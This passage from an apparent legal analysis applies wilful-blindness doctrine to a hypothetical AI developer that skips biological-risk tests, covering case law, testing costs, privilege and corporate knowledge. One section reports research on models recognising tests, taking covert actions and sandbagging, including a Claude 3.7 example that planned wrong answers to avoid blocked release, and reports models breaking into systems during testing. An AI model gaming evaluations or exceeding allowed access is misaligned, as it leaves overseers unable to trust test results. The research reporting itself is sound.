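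Even the older decisions may require less than they seem to. In the 2011 *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, government lawyers Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer told the Supreme Court that none of Heredia's three circuits had required direct evidence of motive. They said the judges in each case were satisfied once prosecutors had shown that the defendant purposely avoided the information. The government had an interest in reading the cases this way, but a motive that jurors must find does differ from one that a judge looks for before instructing them on deliberate ignorance. Kleinfeld conceded that the Ninth Circuit's precedents had been unclear about which was required.

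The brief defended the conviction of David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2000 Geisen helped decide, for financial reasons, to postpone cutting access doors that would have let staff inspect the reactor lid properly. The next year, after another plant found serious cracks around the nozzles in its reactor lid, the regulator asked Davis-Besse what it had inspected. Geisen said inspections had covered 100% of the lid, with deposits obstructing only four or five nozzles. But the plant's 2000 video showed only 23 of the 69 nozzles, and only five could be confirmed free of the deposits that indicate a leak. By his own account, he had not watched the videos or discussed the matter with the colleague reviewing them.

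When the plant shut down in 2002, staff found five cracked nozzles and a cavity where corrosion had destroyed the steel, leaving only a thin layer of cladding. A jury convicted Geisen of knowingly making false statements, and the judge gave him probation and a $7,500 fine.

Geisen argued that he might have had innocent reasons for not knowing the truth. Katyal and colleagues replied that someone who stays ignorant to get a particular decision from a regulator acts just as knowingly as someone who does so to avoid conviction. Their reply is persuasive when the offence is deceiving the regulator, because the regulator is misled either way. If Larkfield skipped the tests to win a government contract on time, then certified to the buyer that its model was below the threshold, it could expect the same reply.

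### Motive as evidence

Even when prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, they often try to, because motive helps them prove the other two elements. In *Global-Tech* the majority used motive to establish avoidance. The justices could think of no reason for Pentalpha's failure to tell its lawyer about SEB's design "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". The testimony of John Sham, the chief executive, did not help his case. When asked whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known about the design, Sham said only that a patent search is not an "easy job" and that this was why he hired lawyers.

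The inference depended on the lack of any other explanation. Telling the lawyer would have taken Pentalpha no time or money, but an evaluation always takes some, so Larkfield can usually offer another reason for not testing. A prosecutor would then have to show that this reason does not fit the facts. For example, lack of time would not explain a decision to skip the automated questions.

A developer's reason for not testing can also be evidence that it suspected a problem. If a manager writes, "If we test this one, we'll be explaining the score to a jury," she seems to expect a bad score. A standing policy of avoiding documents that might help a claimant is much weaker evidence, because a nervous company could apply it even to models it thinks are harmless. The claim about Intel's alleged ban on reading patents had the same weakness.

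### Whether the wilfully blind are as blameworthy as those who know

Judges usually justify the doctrine with the moral claim that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as blameworthy as people who know it (the equal-culpability thesis). A motive requirement has little point if this is true whatever people's reasons for avoiding the truth. But if it is true only of people with bad reasons, the two-element rule punishes some defendants more than they deserve.

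Sarch states the thesis by comparing two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. Under the thesis, the wilfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows. Larkfield's counterpart would be a company that ran the test, got a positive result and released the model anyway, with the same safeguards and hopes of profit.

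Without the requirement that everything else be equal, someone would count as knowing if he was as blameworthy as the least blameworthy person who could commit the crime knowingly. Sarch imagines a secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. She knows what she is doing but deserves little blame. A slightly careless accountant with a crooked client might deserve as little, and it would be absurd to convict him of knowingly aiding the client's fraud.

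In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Justice Kennedy doubted that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly presents perjured testimony is no worse than one who avoids learning that his client is lying. "The answer is not obvious," he wrote, and suggested that it might depend on the lawyer's reasons for staying ignorant. He thought legislators should decide such questions. He added that even if equal blame justified the doctrine in criminal cases, where punishment should match what people deserve, it could not justify it in patent law, whose purpose is to promote progress. The majority replied that it could not see how protecting people who deliberately stay ignorant of others' patent rights would promote progress.

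Kennedy also considered the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can infer actual knowledge from attempts to avoid evidence. A thought experiment in Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) suggests a limit to this inference. Smith and Jones each have a gem that looks like a diamond, and they have the same grounds for thinking their gems are real. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond would scratch it, but he does not try, because he does not want to know. Smith does not know that his gem is a diamond, and refusing the test gives Jones no extra evidence, so Jones does not know either.

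The same is true of an untested model. Larkfield's refusal to test may help jurors work out what its managers already believed, as Kennedy thought, but it gives the managers no new information about what the model can do. If they had only a strong suspicion before the meeting, that was still all they had afterwards, so prosecutors would still need the doctrine of wilful blindness, and someone would have to explain why that suspicion should count as knowledge.

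Husak and Callender do not think equal blame can explain it. They know of no adequate theory for measuring blame, and expect that some wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, some less and a few more. They suspect that many are less culpable because they are couriers with small parts in other people's schemes. In their view, people who produce drugs or organise the trade could hardly stay ignorant of what they are doing. This part of their argument does not fit AI developers. Larkfield designed the product, controls its release and keeps the profits, but can still be ignorant of what the model does, because nobody finds out without testing.

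Their second objection does not depend on the defendant's role. A would-be assassin who misses may be as wicked as one who hits, but no court would convict him of murder, because the murder statute requires a death. They argue that a statute requiring knowledge likewise requires actual knowledge, and that a judge who accepts an equally wicked substitute is punishing by analogy. This argument would protect Larkfield whatever its reasons for not testing. American courts have not accepted it, though Kennedy made much the same point.

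Husak and Callender nevertheless include a motive requirement in their definition of wilful ignorance, to exclude people who failed to look out of laziness or lack of curiosity. They also require that the person had a quick, reliable and ordinary way to find out. A developer that didn't test because it feared lawsuits would meet the motive requirement. It would probably meet the second requirement if it skipped the automated questions, but not if it skipped only the two-month uplift trial.

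### When fear of liability is a bad reason

Wanting to be able to deny knowledge is not always blameworthy. Luban (1999) explains in *Contrived Ignorance* that criminal defence lawyers rarely ask their clients whether they did it. They ask narrow questions, such as what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems too keen to confess. They do this to preserve deniability, the motive that Kleinfeld thought made ignorance criminal.

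In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman (2009) defends these lawyers, along with doctors who do not investigate whether a patient is telling the truth, for example a patient who may be reselling prescribed painkillers. She argues that a test based on motive cannot separate these lawyers and doctors from drug couriers, and proposes asking whether the decision to stay ignorant was justified. Unlike drug couriers, lawyers and doctors have professional obligations to people who need their help.

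On this approach, a developer that fears lawsuits would have to show that its fear justified the risk to other people. It might argue that claimants' lawyers will misuse ambiguous results. That concern has some merit, because a positive screen does not prove that a model helps novices in the laboratory. But Larkfield could address this by running further tests and recording why it discounted the first one. If it stays ignorant instead, it protects itself while leaving strangers exposed to harm that may make them ill, and it has no client or patient whose interests could justify that.

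Luban and another law professor, Alan Michaels, have defended a different test, under which blame depends on what the person would have done if he had known the truth. Simons explains that a wilfully blind person can deserve the same treatment as a knowing one because he would probably have gone ahead anyway. If Larkfield would have released the model unchanged after a positive result, it is as blameworthy under this test as a developer that knew. The result is stranger if Larkfield would have followed its own framework and strengthened the filters. It then looks less blameworthy, even though the public is exposed to the same unprotected model and Larkfield may have skipped the test precisely because it did not want to pay for stronger filters.

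Sarch focuses on what the defendant owed to other people, and holds that someone is culpable to the extent that his action shows too little regard for interests the law protects. According to Simons, Sarch would therefore require proof that a defendant who suspected the truth breached a duty to inform himself before acting. Sarch gives the example of a wilfully ignorant car company head who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on finishing the new headquarters and never to raise the matter with him again.

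If his only reason was that he preferred the building, he would escape liability under a strict motive requirement. That seems wrong, because his reason doesn't excuse him. Jurors might also doubt that this was his only reason, given his order never to mention the subject again.

Sarch also allows for companies with better reasons for not testing. Simons describes Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would deny many others a valuable treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the manufacturer is less culpable than one that knows some patients will suffer severe harm. A developer could make a similar argument against a long uplift trial if its model would do a great deal of good in the meantime. Fear of lawsuits would not strengthen the argument, but it would not defeat it either, because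 Sarch thinks motives should generally matter at sentencing, if at all, and not when a court decides guilt.

This seems the best account of Larkfield's case. It explains why the car executive is blameworthy without condemning every failure to investigate, and it doesn't depend on guesses about what a company would have done. But jurors would have to decide how much checking a developer owed the public, which could make a trial about knowledge resemble one about negligence. Simons prefers a narrower doctrine for a similar reason. He suggests requiring either a wish to avoid legal liability or, more broadly, some other highly culpable reason for not investigating.

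### Two emails about the same decision

Suppose Larkfield's managers think the model is very probably over the threshold and cancel the automated biology questions. In one version, they write in the cancellation email, "A positive result would be the first exhibit in every lawsuit." In the other, they write, "We can't delay the launch again."

In a court that treats motive as an element, only the first email clearly helps the prosecutor. Even then, Larkfield could argue that the Eleventh Circuit's formula refers to having a defence in "a subsequent prosecution", whereas the manager was worried about civil claims. *Global-Tech* suggests that this difference should not matter in a civil case, since the motive in that case was to deny knowledge if someone sued for patent infringement. The second email could decide the case in Larkfield's favour, unless jurors think it was written to persuade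 them.

If motive is only evidence, the first email is still very damaging, because it suggests that the manager expected a bad result and cancelled the questions to avoid seeing one. The second email is weaker evidence but not a defence. In the Ninth Circuit, jurors could find that Larkfield considered the test and deliberately skipped it, and a launch date the company set itself is hardly an emergency.

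On the strictest reading of *Heredia*, motive is irrelevant unless the defendant had no real choice, so the two emails lead to the same verdict. This reading is hard on someone like the son with his mother's suitcase, but it makes little difference to Larkfield, which could have run the questions. It also avoids the incentive a motive requirement would give managers to write about launch dates when they are really worried about lawsuits.

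Many real decisions will involve both reasons. The judge in *Jewell* told the jury that Jewell's ignorance had to be "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth, and a court that took this literally would acquit almost any company with a busy release schedule. It would be more workable to ask whether Larkfield would still have cancelled the questions if it had not been worried about lawsuits.

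## Cost, principle and fear of liability as reasons for not testing a model

Imagine three versions of Larkfield that are about to release the same model after the same warnings. The previous model came close to the biological threshold, a rival has published a positive result for a similar model, and an outside researcher has sent in a credible report. In every version, the managers think there is a 75% chance the new model is over the threshold. They discuss the biological tests, decide against all of them and release the model with its old safeguards. The first Larkfield skips the tests to save money, the second because it objects to them on principle, and the third because it is afraid of lawsuits.

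Jurors would probably find the suspicion element met in each case, because the managers believed the same thing. Avoidance is less certain. Under the Ninth Circuit's two-part rule, a considered decision not to investigate can be enough and an innocent motive is no defence, but someone who had no meaningful choice has not acted deliberately. In a court that also requires a motive, only the Larkfield that feared liability is in obvious danger. In practice, the three companies are hard to tell apart, because one that feared liability can always say it was short of money.

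### What the tests cost

The cheapest tests cost almost nothing. At April 2025 prices, running GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $81 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about $1 on DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). A set of hacking exercises cost $197 on GPT-4.5.

Testing AI agents costs more because the model takes many steps in each attempt. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 a model, on 21,730 attempts covering nine models and nine benchmarks. But a single attempt at each task can be misleading. In one benchmark, a 60% success rate fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole project eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 a model.

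Some tests need materials that are hard to buy. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

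Human trials are the most expensive kind of test. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, though most of that was fixed. METR notes that once the volunteers are in the laboratory, it is easy to give some of them a second AI model, so several developers could share one trial. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the cost of thorough and timely testing of new capabilities at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

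Hugging Face estimates that training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million. A $1.9 million trial is 2% to 4% of that, and the science questions cost a negligible amount by comparison, so a company that trains such a model can normally afford to test it.

Time limits testing more than money does. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to it with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. METR's answer is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. It accepts that a company may then operate at a higher risk for a few months, as long as the company can still tighten the safeguards if the trial goes badly. A developer can do that if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it lets people download the model.

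No developer can run every possible test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can investigate only the dangers they have thought of. Suppose Larkfield lists 20 dangerous tasks, tries each with five sets of tools on three versions of the model, and repeats every combination eight times. That makes 2,400 runs, which would still not cover any dangerous task missing from the list.

Courts therefore can't treat every missing test as avoidance. A missing test matters legally if the company already suspected the problem it would have checked for. The warnings at Larkfield all concerned biology, so the company can't excuse the missing biological tests by saying that it skipped unrelated tests too.

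### When a shortage of money leaves no choice

Suppose the Larkfield that wants to save money is a start-up with $300,000 left. It cannot pay for an uplift trial, so nobody could reasonably say it chose not to run one. But it can pay for the automated questions and a few days of a virologist's time. It can also hold the model back, or block questions about biology until it can afford to learn more. Its lack of money explains why it did not know what the model could do, but not why it released the model anyway.

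That makes a company's position different from that of the driver in *Heredia*, who said that she could not safely stop. Lack of money would leave a developer without a meaningful choice only if it had no cheaper way of finding out and could not wait. This could happen in an emergency. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in Larkfield's old model and the new model was the only quick repair, Larkfield might have to release it within days, without a two-month trial. It would still have an afternoon to run the automated questions, and the excuse would no longer apply once the emergency was over.

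A developer that says it couldn't afford a test usually preferred to spend the money on something else. Jurors can check this by looking at what else the company bought. A developer that refused $5,000 for biological tests but spent $2 million on a launch event had the money for the tests. Similarly, a developer that says it had no time to test before a release date it set itself preferred keeping that date to testing.

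That preference is not a defence under the two-part rule, though a sensible court would probably excuse Larkfield for not running the uplift trial if it had run the cheap tests properly.

Under a motive requirement, the Larkfield that skipped tests to save money wins even when the tests were cheap, as long as jurors believe that money was the reason. The prices above make that hard to believe, because skipping an $81 test doesn't save a meaningful amount for a company that spent tens of millions of dollars training the model.

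### When the developer objects to the test

The Larkfield that declines to test on principle might say the test itself is dangerous. To find out whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, someone has to ask for them, and the company then has the instructions on its computers. A trial with a real pathogen would teach the volunteers how to make it. Tests of autonomous agents have other dangers. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing.

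Evaluators can reduce these risks by using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, letting only a few people see the answers and running the tests on isolated computers. So the objection justifies skipping only those tests that nobody can make safe enough. And if the answers are too dangerous for a handful of Larkfield's own biologists to read, Larkfield should not be selling the public a model that may produce them.

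Developers may also object that tests no longer work because models recognise them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the model took covert actions 24.2% of the time, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it had recognised a test without writing so in 6.5% of cases, while it wrote so openly in 0.8%.

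Those figures concern how a model behaves, but Larkfield needs to know what its model can do. A test understates a model's ability if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was taking a biology test and had read that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and gave the right ones.

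The paper also calculates how much evidence a clean test record provides. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it would misbehave in use, and that a misaligned system misbehaves on 1% of tasks at random. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.00004. But if a misaligned system would always recognise a test and behave well, it would also pass all 1,000, and the odds would still be even.

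Sandbagging weakens a positive result much less than a negative one. Suppose Larkfield's automated questions flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If a model has a 75% chance of being dangerous before the test, a positive result raises that chance to 92%, and a negative one lowers it to 43%. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that would have been flagged hide their ability, so the questions flag only 40% of dangerous models. A positive result still raises the chance to 86%, but a negative one lowers it only to 69%.

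A developer worried about sandbagging therefore has good reason to distrust a reassuring score, but little reason to avoid a test that could produce an alarming one. It also has ways of improving the test that outsiders usually lack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internal workings. Larkfield already has the deepest level because it owns the model.

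If Larkfield sincerely believes that a test cannot reveal anything, it is hard to say that the company skipped it to avoid the truth. Jurors could compare this belief with Larkfield's past conduct. If it advertised its last model's clean score on the same questions, it can't easily claim now that they are meaningless. If jurors do believe Larkfield, it wins in a court that requires a motive. Under the two-part rule, it would win on the test it believed was useless but might lose on others. If an expert could have spent two days trying to get dangerous help from the model, Larkfield would have to explain why that would have been useless too.

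### When the test is a crime

The law sometimes prevents a developer from finding out what a model can do. The clearest example is testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse images. The direct test is to ask the model for one, and if it produces one, the tester has created illegal material.

Mithani reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (September 2025) that US federal law gave no protection to companies or researchers who wanted to run this test. Arkansas and some other states had exempted testers from their own laws, but those exemptions do not protect them from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that companies "may sincerely want to make their models better" but face legal risk in doing so. She made a similar complaint in a New York Times article, which Pixel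 Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute that protects only testers who work for an AI company or have a contract with one, so that offenders cannot pose as researchers. The Justice Department could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers who might otherwise be charged under the computer hacking law, but a later administration could withdraw it. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to protect companies that work in good faith to prevent this material.

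Despite the legal risk, developers can still learn something about whether a model can produce abuse images. Thorn, a charity that builds technology to protect children, suggests treating a model as capable of producing them if it can draw both a child and a nude adult, which evaluators can check separately. Removing one of these abilities is difficult. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about early results from a model whose training data her team had filtered. The filter removed about 94% of the images of one concept, such as children, yet the team could still get the model to draw a child wearing glasses. Some companies also test more directly. An Anthropic spokesperson said that its experts test for child sexual exploitation material, though the company did not describe its methods in detail.

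An image developer has not chosen ignorance if it doesn't test whether its model can produce sexual images of children because the test itself would be illegal. That excuse doesn't cover skipping lawful checks. If the developer knows that its model can draw both children and nude adults, it already has a specific suspicion that the model could combine them, and it can filter requests and results without running the illegal test.

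Britain has started to remove the legal barrier. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they test whether a technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The defence can cover child abuse images, extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images. The regulations can also set conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

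According to the UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models. The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection under it until a minister has made the regulations and authorised them. Once British developers can apply for authorisation, they will find it harder to say that the law stopped them from finding out what their models can produce.

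The same Act also creates an offence of possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to create child abuse images. That offence did not take effect when the Act passed. A defendant who claims ignorance must prove both that he did not know what he had and that he "did not have cause to suspect" it. Someone who suspected and chose not to find out would fail that test, so prosecutors would not need the doctrine of wilful blindness. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the offence targets people who optimise models specifically to create this material, so it is not aimed at ordinary developers.

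None of this helps Larkfield with its biological tests, which are generally legal if the testers handle the results and any materials properly.

### Acting as if the result were positive

A developer can also skip the final test and assume the model is dangerous. Anthropic took this kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar one in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies had run biological tests, but the results were inconclusive.

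A fourth Larkfield could take this approach. It skips the uplift trial, records that the model is probably over the threshold, turns on strong filters and restricts risky customers. Ignorance usually helps a company by saving the cost of the safeguards that a bad result would require and by letting the company deny knowledge later. This Larkfield has paid for the safeguards and put its suspicion in writing, so it has gained neither benefit.

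A court that applied the two-part rule mechanically could still find both elements, because the managers thought it highly probable that the model was dangerous and chose not to confirm it. But that finding would add little to a claimant's case, because Larkfield would be treated as knowing the model was dangerous, and it has already done what its framework requires once it knows. The claimant would have to show that the safeguards were too weak, or that Larkfield told somebody the model was below the threshold.

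The precaution has to work, however. Larkfield can skip testing the model's ability without losing much, but it must still test the filters, since untested filters may not stop anyone. It must also consider how far over the threshold the model might be. OpenAI's framework has a tier above the one OpenAI assumed for ChatGPT agent. If the warnings suggest that a model could belong in that top tier, a company that assumes the middle one may again be avoiding evidence.

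METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, partly because using them early helps developers reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions that their filters block. Blocking such questions gives an honest company a reason to keep investigating whether it needs the filters, and that reason grows stronger as more questions are blocked.

### What fear of liability looks like in the records

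If Larkfield chose not to test its model because it feared lawsuits, it is unlikely to say so. Prosecutors will have to infer its reasons from several kinds of evidence.

Suppose that on Monday Larkfield's safety team books two biologists and $30,000 of computing for the following Monday. On Wednesday the rival publishes its positive result. On Thursday the managers meet the company's lawyers, and on Friday one of the managers cancels the booking. The $30,000 goes back into the general budget and stays unspent. The following week a manager tells the team to discuss biology "by phone only". Nobody has mentioned lawsuits in writing, but a jury could reasonably conclude that Larkfield was not short of money and that something changed between Monday and Friday.

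If Larkfield had cut the testing budget in the spring, before the warnings arrived, the cut would prove very little about what its managers feared. A cut made two days after bad news is much harder to explain by cost, particularly if the company still ran equally expensive tests of other abilities.

The instruction to use the phone is ambiguous. *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies often avoid writing about risks because one email can later prove that they knew. It quotes a complaint, from a guide to "safe communication", about engineers who put a possible design problem in an email and misuse legal words. This advice has a harmless version, in which a lawyer reasonably asks staff not to call a product "defective" when they mean that it sometimes crashes.

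Even an order not to write about a danger at all doesn't prove wilful blindness on its own. If Larkfield's staff ran the questions and told each other the results by phone, Larkfield knew the results. The order would then be evidence that Larkfield was hiding what it knew, and a prosecutor should allege actual knowledge. The order supports wilful blindness only if it stopped someone from learning the results, for example by preventing the biologists from reporting them to the managers who decided on the release.

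Fear of what test records might show has some reasonable basis. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry body Tech Coalition, warns that a rise in harmful outputs does not always mean that a system has become more dangerous. The company may have tested more. A claimant's lawyer could present the rise to a jury without that explanation. Larkfield can supply it by recording how many tests it ran and what changed, but only if it keeps testing.

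The version of Larkfield that avoided testing for fear of liability has almost no defence under the two-part rule, because it suspected the truth, could easily have checked and deliberately did not. A motive requirement is also meant to cover this version, although prosecutors must then prove that fear was its motive.

The table compares the reasons in a case where the managers considered the tests, believed the model was very probably over the threshold and added no safeguards, and where the court accepts a deliberate failure to investigate as avoidance. The row on forbidden tests is about the image developer and what it suspected.

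| Why the developer did not test | Wilfully blind under the two-part rule? | Wilfully blind if the court requires a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| It could neither pay nor wait | No | No |
| It preferred to spend the money elsewhere | Probably, if a cheap test was available | No |
| It thought the test too dangerous or useless | Yes, if it could have used a safer or better one | No |
| The law prohibited the test | No, unless it also skipped lawful checks | No |
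| It feared that the result would be used in court | Yes | Yes |

### What privilege hides

Attorney-client privilege makes fear of liability difficult to prove as a motive, because the best evidence of it is often a conversation with a lawyer. A claimant can normally obtain an email in which a manager tells a colleague, "A positive result would sink us in court," but not the same sentence in a confidential request for legal advice. American courts also generally do not let jurors assume that a privileged document is damaging.

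Attorney-client privilege protects what people say to their lawyers but not the underlying facts, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A manager can refuse to repeat her lawyer's advice about the evaluation, but she still has to say whether the company booked the biologists, who cancelled them and what happened to the money.

Not every conversation with a lawyer is privileged. In-house lawyers often give business advice as well as legal advice, and in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that a communication with both purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose is legal advice. An email from Larkfield's lawyer that mainly discusses the launch schedule would probably not be privileged.

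A developer might try to get the information without the risk by having its lawyers commission the tests. Capital One, an American bank, tried something similar after a data breach in 2019. Its lawyers hired a security company, Mandiant, to investigate, and the bank resisted giving Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. Larkfield already tests its models before release as a normal part of business, so a claimant could make the same argument about its results.

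Privilege has two further limits. Under the crime-fraud exception, it does not protect communications in which a client seeks advice to commit a crime or fraud. Whether a test result would be discoverable is an ordinary legal question. But if Larkfield asked its lawyer how to certify to a government buyer that the model was below the threshold, while expecting that to be false, a judge might order the company to disclose the exchange. The second limit applies when a company uses legal advice as a defense. If Larkfield argues that its lawyers approved the decision, it will usually have to reveal what they said.

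Under the two-part rule, a prosecutor often does not need the lawyers' emails, because unprivileged records show that Larkfield considered the tests and cancelled them. If motive is a separate element, those emails may be the only direct proof of it. A motive requirement therefore gives companies a reason to discuss safety testing mainly with their lawyers, so that a court is less likely to learn why they stopped testing.

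### One question for mixed motives

Most companies will resemble more than one version of Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield's managers cancel both the automated questions and the uplift trial at a single meeting. The head of finance mentions the budget, a researcher says that models cheat on tests, and a lawyer says that a claimant could obtain the results. To decide which reason counted, courts that care about motive could ask whether Larkfield would have run the tests if nobody could ever use the results against it.

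Larkfield would almost certainly have run the automated questions if it had not feared liability, because they take an afternoon and cost very little, and it had run them on its previous model. It might well have skipped the uplift trial even without that fear, because the trial would have delayed the release by at least two months. It is therefore better to ask about each test separately than to ask why Larkfield "did not test".

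Jurors cannot observe whether Larkfield would have tested the model if cost had not been a concern, but they can look at what it did in similar situations. If an outside institute offered to run the questions for free and Larkfield refused, money was not the obstacle. If Larkfield paid for equally expensive tests that could only make it look good, such as tests of how well the model writes software, its budget explanation looks weak.

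The question also has to be about using the result rather than running the test. An image developer would probably test for child abuse images if Congress promised that it would not be prosecuted for doing so. But it differs from the frightened Larkfield because it fears committing a crime by testing, and would fear that even if the law barred every court from seeing the result.

"Used against it" needs a definition too. A positive result can hurt Larkfield without a court case, because its own framework would require stronger filters and fewer customers. If Larkfield skipped the questions only to avoid that, it would have skipped them even with guaranteed legal immunity. Asking what it would have done with immunity would therefore clear it of fearing liability, even though it stayed ignorant so that it could keep selling a model it thought was probably dangerous. Sarch's car executive, who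 preferred a new headquarters to an emissions investigation, would be cleared in the same way.

Asking whether the developer would have run the test without the legal risk also gives an odd answer when either of two reasons would have been enough to stop it. Suppose Larkfield really had run out of money for the uplift trial, and its managers had also agreed never to run one because of the legal risk. Larkfield would not have run the trial even without the legal risk, so on this approach fear made no difference. Yet the managers had decided to stay ignorant, and would have done so even if Larkfield could have afforded the trial. A court could deal with this by also asking whether fear alone would have been enough to stop the test.

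Finally, the question presupposes that Larkfield had a single state of mind. The head of finance may have voted to save money, the lawyer may have wanted to avoid creating a document that could be used against the company, and the chief executive may have signed the cancellation without asking either of them for their reasons.

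## Whose suspicion and whose decision count inside a company

A company holds beliefs only through its employees, and they may not all believe the same thing. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield tries the new model on a virology problem and concludes that it is very probably over the biological threshold, but tells nobody. A product manager who doesn't know about her conclusion cancels the biological evaluation to protect the release date. Months earlier, a company lawyer had advised the safety team not to put test results in writing.

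The engineer suspected the truth but did nothing to avoid learning it. The manager who cancelled the test had no such suspicion. The lawyer made it less likely that a warning would spread, but knew nothing about this model. Larkfield is wilfully blind only if a court can combine one person's suspicion with another's actions.

### When one employee is enough

Under US federal law, a company is generally responsible for what its employees, even junior ones, do and know while doing their jobs. If one employee meets both elements of wilful blindness, Larkfield does too. This would happen if the engineer were in charge of booking the evaluation and dropped it because of what she had seen, or if she warned the manager, who then cancelled the test to avoid finding out.

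Neither happened here. A court could attribute the engineer's suspicion to Larkfield, but it would still need somebody who deliberately avoided confirming it. The manager's decision was deliberate, but she could not have been trying to avoid a fact that had never occurred to her.

### Adding up what employees know: *Bank of New England*

Prosecutors have sometimes argued that a company knows everything its employees collectively know. The First Circuit accepted this argument in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the best-known decision to do so. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed several cheques at once with a single teller, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. A jury convicted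 the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers charged with him.

The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, replied that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

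However, the bank also had to have acted wilfully, and the judge did not let jurors find that by combining innocent states of mind. They had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other staff thought he might be a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting his cheques to avoid the rule. The First Circuit held that jurors could find flagrant indifference in the bank's failure even to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable.

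This second route comes close to treating a company as wilfully blind even when no one in it is, since the judge also asked whether the bank "as an organization" had consciously avoided learning the rules. But the route depended on how courts had interpreted "willfully" in regulatory statutes, and 24 years later the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech* that indifference is not enough for wilful blindness.

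Adding up employees' knowledge also works better for facts than for suspicions. Suppose one Larkfield employee knows only that the previous model came close to the threshold, and another knows only that the new model got a positive result on the automated questions. With the invented figures used earlier, the first should think there is a 43% chance that the new model is dangerous, and the second should think 50%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should think 75%. Under the First Circuit's approach, Larkfield has both pieces. But nobody there has put them together, so nobody believes the 75% figure, and the suspicion element requires an actual belief.

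### How later courts limited collective knowledge

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to let the government prove a False Claims Act case by combining what different employees knew. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest. It was also working for businesses with a stake in that recycling. A jury had awarded the government almost $2 million, which the trial judge tripled before adding $577,500 in penalties.

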